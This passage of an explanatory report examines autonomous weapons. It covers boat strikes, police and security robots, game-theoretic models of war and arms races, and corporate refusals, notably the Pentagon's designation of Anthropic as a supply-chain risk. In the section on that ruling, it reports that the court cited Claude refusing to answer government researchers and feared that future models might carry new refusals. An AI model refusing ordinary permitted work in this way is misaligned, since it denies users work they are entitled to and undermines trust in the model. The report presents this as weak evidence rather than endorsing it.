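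In the wider campaign, American strikes on boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs had killed at least 246 people by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. Southern Command attributes the latest strike to a separate task force acting on intelligence about the boat, which implies that people chose the target.

Drones may have carried out at least one of the strikes. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Ecuadorian fishermen allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. The fishermen do not suggest that software picked the boat.

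The new unit's own role is less clear. In May, its founder, General Frank Donovan, said in Defense One's *Q&A with SOUTHCOM commander Gen. Frank Donovan* (2026) that most of the systems his command was considering were for surveillance. The unit deployed its first systems to Guantánamo Bay in October to support the task force, according to Diario Las Américas' *El Comando Sur despliega los primeros sistemas de guerra autónoma*. América TeVé's *DRONES EN GUANTÁNAMO* notes that official information does not specify how autonomous they are. Sanchez summarises an interview that month in which Donovan told Breaking Defense that autonomous systems were "taking the fight to the enemy", which could have meant attacking boats or finding them for others to attack.

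Donovan does want the human decision to come earlier. He told Defense One he would like to move away from drones that a pilot steers by video, and that people who ask about the final decision to strike need to think differently. "The approval to launch the system, or even put it in place, is lethal," he said. His remark would cover last-mile autonomy, but also a weapon that searched an area and picked a boat itself.

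Such a weapon would be particularly unreliable against smugglers, because a drone cannot see the cargo that makes a boat a target. Suppose that 1,000 small boats cross an area and ten carry drugs. Software that recognises suspicious routes and speeds flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest, for a total of about 29 boats. This would help a coast guard, which could stop and search 29 boats instead of 1,000, but a weapon that attacked every flagged boat would hit about 20 innocent ones.

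The military reasons for autonomy are also weaker here than in Ukraine. CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* recommends the region as a testing ground partly because criminal groups have much weaker electronic warfare and air defences than the forces that American troops have faced elsewhere. A drone can therefore usually stay connected to a human operator. CSIS also finds that American drug seizures have not meaningfully declined since the strikes began, so striking more boats, with or without autonomous weapons, would probably not achieve much.

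The campaign does show how a government can get around the stricter rules that apply to police. President Trump says that the United States is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels. On that view, the military may attack suspected smugglers as enemy fighters, whereas a coast guard would have to arrest them. Freedom Bunker reports that the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul counted 68 strikes by August 2026 and called them unlawful. If courts and legislators accept the president's position, the government could buy autonomous weapons for what used to be law enforcement without changing the law on policing.

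### Is there a market for machines that choose?

Most police forces want robots for searching buildings, inspecting suspicious packages and watching from the air. Using robots for these jobs keeps officers out of danger, and none of the jobs requires a weapon. Police mostly don't face the pressures that push armies towards letting machines choose targets. Suspects rarely jam radio links, police do not launch hundreds of drones at once, and in a standoff they can often wait. Cost per hit is also a useless measure for police, because their best outcome is usually an arrest in which nobody gets hurt.

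Defence against drones could be an exception. CSIS reports that Mexico and Colombia each recorded hundreds of criminal drone attacks in 2025, and that a gang in Rio de Janeiro dropped explosives on police from drones. Colombia's outgoing president announced a $1.68 billion investment in counter-drone technology. A small drone may give its victims only seconds to respond, so the case for automatic fire is much stronger than in a typical arrest. If police forces buy machines that select targets, the first will probably be for shooting down drones. That use would be narrow as long as the targets were aircraft, although bullets fired over a city could still hit people on the ground.

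The law permits much less force against people in policing than in war. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, whereas UN principles from 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer has to judge what a particular person is about to do, so a target profile based on shape or heat is almost no help. A robot also weakens the usual justification for shooting, because an officer at a control desk is not in danger. In Dallas, the police could argue that Johnson still threatened other people, but they could not have argued this about a burglar who attacked only the robot.

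Private guards have even less legal room to use lethal force, and courts have already ruled on a crude automatic weapon used to guard property. In 1967, an Iowa couple rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured Marvin Katko, who had broken in to take old bottles and jars. A jury awarded him $30,000, and in 1971 the state's supreme court upheld the award because an owner may not use deadly force merely to protect property. The trap's target profile had only one feature, an opening door, but a better sensor would not have helped the couple, since Katko was in fact a burglar.

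Liability also gives security firms a reason not to arm robots. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year to staff one post around the clock. A robot at $9 an hour would cost about $79,000, saving $121,000. If the robot were armed and killed someone by mistake, a $10 million judgment would wipe out a year's savings from about 83 such robots. An insurer would have hardly any past claims from which to estimate the risk, so it would probably charge a great deal or refuse coverage. The firm can avoid this problem by leasing an unarmed robot that calls a guard. It would keep most of the savings, because guards spend most of their time watching and very little using force.

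Even unarmed robots have performed poorly. A Knightscope robot knocked over a toddler at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. New York's police leased one to patrol the Times Square subway station in 2023, but officers had to accompany it, so it saved little labour, and the city ended the trial within months. Ryan Gariepy, who founded the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, told The Spokesman-Review that AI systems are not ready to make life-and-death decisions because they "fail in unexpected ways". Reliability will probably improve, and cheap robots will let more organisations try them. The law and the threat of lawsuits will probably remain obstacles for longer, at least where victims can sue. In a country where people living near a remote mine cannot sue, a guard company there would save the same $121,000 and might never have to pay damages for a death.

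## Does cheaper automated force make violence more likely?

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn that these weapons will make wars more common. A government that sends machines risks less money and fewer of its own people, so it may use force in disputes that were not worth a war before. Its rivals then build similar machines, and each side has more to fear from the other. Researchers have observed parts of this sequence with remotely piloted drones. For weapons that select their own targets, the argument still rests almost entirely on models and analogy.

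The saving is the easiest part to observe. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) compares a $17 million crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane with a similarly capable Predator drone, which costs just over $4 million. The drone's price excludes its ground staff and infrastructure, but it has no crew on board to be killed if an enemy shoots it down.

Most of this saving, though, comes from taking the crew out of the aircraft rather than from letting software choose the target. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) point out in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* that a more autonomous drone gives no extra protection to a pilot who already sits far from the battlefield. Ukrainian pilots do gain some protection, because they work near the front and their radio signals reveal where they are. Studies of drones are therefore good evidence about the effects of removing people from danger, but only indirect evidence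 about the effects of letting machines choose targets.

### When is a dispute worth fighting over?

Suppose a government attacks whenever its expected gain, *pV*, exceeds the cost of fighting, *c*, where *p* is its probability of winning and *V* is the value it places on the prize. Take ten disputes worth 10, 20 and so on up to 100 units, each with a 60% chance of winning and a cost of 45 units. The government attacks only in the three disputes worth more than 75. If machines cut the cost to 27, the threshold falls to 45 and the government attacks in six.

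This leaves out the possibility of a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly for both sides, both would usually be better off with some settlement than with fighting. In the dispute worth 100, the attacker expects 15 from a war (60 minus 45) and the defender expects −5 (40 minus 45). Both would rather accept any division that gives the attacker between 15 and 100. If fighting costs each side only 27, the attacker's share must fall between 33 and 87, a narrower range.

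Many deals that both sides would prefer to war still exist, but the attacker can insist on more. Cheaper force might therefore lead to tougher demands more often than to wars. Wars would still start when one side misjudged the other's strength or did not trust it to keep its word, and these problems are more likely to lead to war when fewer deals are acceptable to both sides.

### The RAND model

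*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026) is a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023 to the graduate school of RAND, an American policy institute. It uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers, in which a competitor of the United States can use force against a third country and the United States tries to deter it by credibly committing to fight. According to the dissertation, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give the competitor slightly more reason to attack.

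In a simpler game with invented numbers, the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on which country the machines help. The competitor values the third country at 100, and fighting reduces its payoff by 50. It wins 80% of the time if the United States stays out and 30% of the time if the United States intervenes. The competitor attacks if it thinks American intervention is unlikely enough.

| Situation | Competitor attacks if it puts the chance of intervention below |
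|---|---|
| No robots | 60% |
| Robots cut its cost of fighting to 40 | 80% |
| The same, but American robots cut its chance of beating the United States to 10% | 57% |
| The same lower cost, but the third country's robots cut its chance of winning alone to 50% | 50% |

In the second row, robots make an attack more attractive. In the last two rows, they make it less attractive on balance, even though fighting is still cheaper than it was. The prediction of more war thus depends on attackers gaining more from the technology than defenders do.

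RAND recommends that the United States improve its prospects of success and lower the cost of mobilising its forces, rather than the economic cost of fighting. Easier mobilisation makes US intervention more believable, which in the table means that the competitor considers intervention more likely.

The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This gives no support to the idea that robots bring political benefits by making war more popular, at least in Russia. But it doesn't rule out a small effect, and Russia's government may not care much what the public thinks.

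### What drones have done to support for force

Walsh and Schulzke measured public attitudes more directly. In early 2015, they recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied in whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and in whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, protect oil shipments, stop mass killings or keep a government from being overthrown. About 300 people read each story and rated their support for the attack on a four-point scale.

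Readers supported drone strikes more than ground troops for every purpose, and more than piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. The differences were small: on average, replacing drones with one of the alternatives moved support from just below "somewhat approve" slightly towards "somewhat disapprove". The effect of drones was about as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

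Even this may exaggerate the effect, because someone who reads that leaders have chosen drones may infer something about the conflict itself, such as that it would be especially dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments in which readers believed that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. The result is more convincing because it weakens Walsh's own earlier finding. But in real politics leaders do choose the weapon, and the public draws inferences from that choice, so the original experiment may still be a better guide to how people react to the news.

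Voters do not order attacks, but Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents and national security officials were also more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. Real campaigns are harder to interpret. For example, the small boats in the American campaign against alleged smugglers pose little threat even to crewed aircraft, so we can't tell from that campaign how much difference removing the crew makes.

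Drones may also make it easier to contain a crisis. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference".

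To test this pattern, Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals planned a response to the loss of an American aircraft. He randomly varied only whether the aircraft had a crew. The games, along with survey experiments on military officers, supported his view that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The finding covers only the government that loses the aircraft. If a drone kills people, their government has as much reason for anger as if a pilot had killed them.

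If drones make incidents easier to start but slower to escalate, they could lead to more wars or fewer. Suppose crewed aircraft lead to ten incidents and 20% become wars, which makes two wars. If drones double the incidents to twenty but only 5% escalate, there is one war. If 15% escalate, there are three. Nobody has measured these rates, so the drone research does not establish whether drones cause more wars overall.

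### Two states and an arms race

Rivals could make everyone less safe by responding to each other's automation, even if no government wants a war. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether people or machines will choose targets. If only one switches to machines, it gains a military advantage *a* and its rival loses the same amount. Each state that switches also creates a risk *r* for both, because machines may start fights by accident or speed up a crisis. If both switch, their advantages cancel but both risks remain. With *a* = 3 and *r* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

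| | B: people choose | B: machines choose |
|---|---|---|
| **A: people choose** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A: machines choose** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B relies on people, A gets 2 by switching to machines and 0 by not switching. If B relies on machines, A gets −2 by switching and −4 by not switching. B faces the same choice, so both switch and each gets −2, although each would have gotten 0 if neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis used similar reasoning in 1978 to explain how one state's defensive preparations can frighten others into arming.

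The result follows whenever *a* is greater than *r*, but the table is no evidence that real weapons meet this condition. CLAWS (2026), a study from an Indian army think tank, applies the prisoner's dilemma to a scenario exercise of its own design and concludes that autonomous weapons push states towards escalation, but this is also a result about a model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, offers the war in Ukraine as empirical validation because both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting and would have used more of any weapon that was useful, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether states at peace could agree to keep people choosing targets.

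### When restraint is the better choice

If the weapons are unreliable, there may be no dilemma. Suppose machines that choose their own targets miss so often that *a* is only 0.5. A state that switches alone then gets −0.5 instead of 0, and one that switches after its rival gets −2 instead of −1.5. Both states therefore prefer to keep people choosing the targets, with or without a treaty.

A strong enough fear of accidents has the same effect. If *r* rises to 4 while *a* stays at 3, switching makes a state worse off whatever its rival does. But a self-interested government will count only the risk that its own machines create for it. It will ignore accidents that kill foreigners unless their government might retaliate, so the fear of accidents will restrain it less than if it counted that harm too.

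There are grounds to fear that automated weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, recalls that an Amazon listing for a book about fly genetics once reached more than $23.6 million because two sellers' programs were setting prices based on each other's, and each increase led to another. Two armed systems could respond to each other in a similar way, with less time for anyone to notice. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) suggests learning from past cases in which autonomous systems engaged friendly or civilian targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, but neither mistake started a war because both aircraft were friendly.

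States that interact repeatedly can also sustain restraint by threatening to abandon it if the other side cheats. With the original payoffs, a state that cheats gains 2 a year until its rival notices, after which both get −2 a year. If detection takes one year, a state does no better by cheating as long as it values each year at least half as much as the one before. If detection takes five years, that threshold rises to 87%. Restraint therefore requires patient governments and limits that each side can check. Such limits are hard to check when a software update can change whether a human or the machine chooses the target.

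The size of an arms race also depends on how strongly states react to each other. If one state buys 100 extra drones and each side then answers the other's latest purchase with half as many, the two buy 200 in total. If each answers with 90% as many, they buy 1,000. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, found in a model of autonomous forces that arms races shrink when nations are less "reactive" to each other. In the same model, a weaker nation could beat a stronger one that required "too much" human control. That would make restraint a military disadvantage, but the result comes from a model, not from observed combat. Wilmes (2024) notes that researchers have mostly studied arms races in the context of nuclear weapons and the Cold War, and missile silos are much easier to count than software.

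### Soldiers and police who can refuse

A ruler who wants to shoot protesters needs people to do it, and they may refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses this point in a broader argument that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If a government treats its security forces, or the communities they come from, too badly, the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow.

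Kulveit and colleagues support the general argument with the example of "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil. These states depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. The comparison is reasonable, although scholars disagree about how much oil itself causes authoritarian rule. It is only indirect evidence about the effects of replacing soldiers, because oil states still need them.

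Cases of refusal are more direct evidence. Refusal protects people only when a ruler cannot find enough others to obey. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support soon collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The government court-martialled him and used other troops, who killed hundreds of people or more.

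Autonomy matters more when rulers use force against their own people than it does in wars between states. A drone pilot working by remote control is protected but can still refuse to fire. A weapon that attacks anyone in a city square after curfew only needs someone to activate it, so a ruler might need a few dozen obedient technicians instead of thousands of soldiers. Those technicians could still refuse or sabotage the weapons, and whoever controlled the weapons could use them in a coup.

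An essay in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons would appeal to authoritarian regimes because machines never disobey orders or feel sympathy. They also would not loot or take revenge, as soldiers sometimes do against orders. There is no confirmed case of a government using autonomous weapons to suppress its own population, so the danger is a forecast based on how rulers have used human forces. Repression could also increase without more deaths, because people who believed the machines would fire might stay at home.

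### The case for the machines

Deterrence is probably the best reason to think that autonomous weapons could reduce violence. If defenders' machines make an attack likely to fail, the attack will not be worthwhile even at a low price. In the earlier example with ten disputes, cheaper machines raised the number worth fighting over from three to six. If the defender's machines also cut the attacker's chance of winning from 60% to 36%, that number falls back to three.

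NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, presents a framework for deterring a Chinese attack on an American partner in the Indo-Pacific. It draws on two ways, also identified by Fearon, for a government to show that it will fight. The government can sink costs by paying for forces in advance, or tie its hands by making it damaging to back down later. Cheap drones are a weak signal of the first kind unless the government buys a great many. But weapons that will fire on an invasion fleet without further orders could tie its hands very firmly, because an attacker could no longer hope that the defender would back down. They might also fire on a ship that had strayed off course. There is no direct evidence that autonomous weapons have deterred an attack, and such evidence would be hard to get because a deterred attack never happens and so can't be observed.

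Smaller states may gain the most from cheap defence, because they cannot match a large neighbour's tanks or soldiers. Ukraine's drones have greatly increased Russia's losses when it advances. But Ukraine built most of them after the 2022 invasion, so the war does not show whether having them earlier would have prevented it. Small states and armed groups can also use cheap drones to attack.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a student paper from the US Naval War College, rejects the worry that the weapons would make war easier and argues for adopting them because they will save lives. Fewer deaths per war could outweigh a higher chance of war. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, an average of 200 deaths. If machines reduce soldiers' deaths to 400, the chance of war can rise to just over 14% before the average exceeds 200.

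That sum assumes that wars stay the same length. Fewer losses could also let a government continue a war it would otherwise have to end. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* reports that Russia's military wants robots to replace soldiers, partly to reduce losses and rely less on manpower, though its efforts lag behind those of several other countries. If Russia achieved this, it would lose fewer soldiers but might fight for longer, and more civilians might die.

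Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that cheaper automated force could also make it easier to stop a massacre. A government that would not risk its soldiers to protect foreigners might send machines. Their experiment only partly supports this, since participants preferred drones to ground troops for humanitarian interventions, but not to piloted aircraft.

Finally, machines might kill fewer bystanders because they can be more precise and do not panic. In 2018, *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American military research organisation CNA, judged that the commonly feared problems with autonomy posed little real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that includes other safeguards. That was well before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where nobody could see the building in the drone's path. Even if the software improves, greater precision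 reduces total harm only if the number of attacks does not rise enough to offset it. If each strike harms half as many civilians but an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian harm rises by 50%.

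## Can companies, workers and investors refuse?

Companies face the same problem as states in an arms race, because if one turns down an order, a competitor may take it. Several companies have still refused some military uses of their products, and some workers and investors have refused to take part. Few of them object to all autonomous weapons, so the exact wording of each refusal matters.

### Robot makers' promises

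In August 2014, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics promised not to make armed robots that "remove humans from the loop". It was probably the first company to do so, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*. Clearpath kept its military customers, and making an armed robot that a soldier aimed and fired would not have broken the promise. In 2017, its founders and other company heads signed a letter urging the United Nations to act. Clearpath Robotics (2017) described the letter as the first joint position by AI and robotics companies.

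Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Clearpath and three other companies went further in October 2022. In an open letter published in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. This rules out mounting a gun on a robot dog even if a person fires it.

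The letter has large gaps, though. It does not cover machines designed as weapons from the start. The companies promised to review customers' plans only "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Nobody checks whether the companies comply, and there is no penalty if they don't.

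None of the six companies is known to have armed one of its own robots since. Boston Dynamics also backed a 2023 bill in Massachusetts that would have banned most armed robots, with an exception for the military. Its owner, the Hyundai group, makes tanks through another subsidiary, so the promise covers only one of the group's product lines.

Customers have been harder to control. US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog a year after Unitree signed the letter. A company that sells tens of thousands of cheap robots can't learn what every buyer intends, and a buyer who plans to add a gun has no reason to mention it. Armies can also go to Ghost Robotics, which did not sign. Its chief executive at the time said the company restricted only which countries could buy its robots and would not tell government customers how to use them. The letter has probably kept guns off Boston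 Dynamics' robots, but it hasn't stopped armies that want armed robot dogs from getting them.

### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude language models, is a much harder test of refusal because the Pentagon fought back. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

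Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to all the department's AI contracts in a January 2026 memo. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

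Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Transformer quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Better models would therefore remove his objection to the weapons, but would also make mass surveillance easier.

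Amodei has also warned that swarms of AI-powered drones could form an unbeatable army, according to The Spokesman-Review. But the reason he gave the Pentagon for refusing the weapons was Claude's reliability, and a more reliable Claude would not prevent such an army and might bring it closer.

The refusal also permitted a lot of military targeting. Steckler found that Claude helped the Maven system process 5,000 targets a day. This was decision support, which neither limit ruled out as long as people approved the targets.

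### The supply-chain designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

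Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

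Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

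Anthropic lost its other case, in Washington. In April, the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation under the second law. Its order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), treats Anthropic's refusal, not its public criticism, as the reason Hegseth acted. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

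The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive, but decided that the second does not. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

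Some of the majority's evidence was weak. Steptoe reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work. The majority also worried that Anthropic might build new restrictions into a future model. This is harder to dismiss, because the company does train Claude to refuse some tasks, and testing a model before use may not reveal every case in which it would refuse.

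On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use Claude.

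On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be much wider than the two in the court record, which shows that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other limits.

### OpenAI's agreement

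OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. One of its stated limits was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which sounds much like Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud and not for "edge devices", meaning computers inside equipment such as drones. It reasoned that a weapon fighting on its own needs a model on board, because an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

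The cloud-only condition would keep an OpenAI model out of a drone like the ones that flew to Zaporizhzhia. But such drones don't need one, since a small classifier on a cheap board can recognise a target. Before the drones lose contact, a large model in a data centre could still pick the area, assign the drones and set which kinds of object they attack. Transformer reports this objection from Anthropic and a person familiar with the companies' negotiations.

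OpenAI also promised a human role in decisions "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". American policy does not require a person to approve each target, and the Pentagon can change its policy. OpenAI said that classifiers, programs that monitor how customers use its models, would help it check compliance. According to the same person, the classifiers could not detect whether a human had really reviewed a strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

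The Spokesman-Review reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published principles requiring "appropriate levels of human authorization" and "human-defined operational parameters" in any system it supports that uses force. These requirements are weaker than a ban on directing autonomous weapons, because a commander who activates such a weapon and sets its area, duration and target profile has authorised it and defined its parameters. The table gives the most likely reading of each set of limits in three cases.

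| Use | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's agreement | OpenAI's July principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets and a person approves each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A cloud model plans an attack, then drones choose targets on arrival | Probably prohibited | Unclear | Allowed if a person authorises the attack and sets its limits |
| A model inside the drone chooses the target | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed on the same condition |

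The cloud-only condition would still prohibit the last use while it remained in the agreement. The Pentagon has not published the whole contract, so other clauses may widen or narrow these limits.

### Workers and Project Maven

The best-known refusal by workers was at Google, over an earlier version of Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the company to leave "the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one in 20 staff, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

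The protesters were in a strong position because the contract was worth a tiny share of Google's revenue, while the company depended on engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire. They changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got the software from other contractors, above all Palantir, a data analysis company whose Maven contract had a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion by 2025.

Google also dropped its promise in February 2025, when it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Hassabis had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The company had also become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 people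 in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Workers protested again after the Pentagon punished Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review reports a wave of protests and a handful of resignations in 2026. A top robotics expert at OpenAI was among those who resigned, and protesters left body bags outside the company's San Francisco office. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

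OpenAI kept its agreement. The protests may have influenced the principles it published in July, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Workers have less leverage over companies founded to make weapons, because people who object to the work are unlikely to take jobs there.

### Investors' exclusion lists

Investors can refuse to buy a weapons maker's shares or lend it money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, publishes a list of companies whose shares it will not hold. Some are on the list because they help to produce nuclear weapons or cluster munitions. Investors find it easier to agree on cluster munitions because a 2008 treaty defines and bans them. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so each fund would have to decide for itself which of them justify excluding a company.

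The supply chain makes it harder for investors to decide which companies to exclude. A fund that excluded every company whose components ended up in autonomous weapons would have to sell its shares in Nvidia, whose Jetson boards are civilian products that have been used in them. In November 2025, Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while it reviewed the rules, partly out of concern that the fund might have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

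Selling shares does little direct harm to the company, because somebody else buys them. Two finance professors, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimated in 2021 that ethical divestment changes a company's cost of capital too little to affect its investment decisions. Investors' exclusion lists may still add to a weapon's stigma. The American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, after years of pressure from campaigners and investors. But it cited weak orders and difficulty getting government approval for foreign sales, so the loss of customers probably mattered more.

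A refusal to fund young companies should matter more, because they depend on a few investors to pay for factories and engineers. European public lenders once limited such funding, but they have been relaxing their rules since Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, used to finance dual-use projects only if they expected more than half their revenue to come from civilian customers. It dropped that condition in 2024 and opened its lending to more military projects in 2025, but it still excludes weapons and ammunition. A surveillance drone can qualify under such rules even if an army could later arm it. The bank's investment arm also backs many European venture capital funds, which have to follow its restrictions when they choose companies.

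Some investors defended a refusal in court. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility were among those that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, more than any company had raised in a listing before, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors bought those shares for Claude's commercial prospects, so the sale does not show that they approved of the refusal.

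### When does refusal change what the buyer gets?

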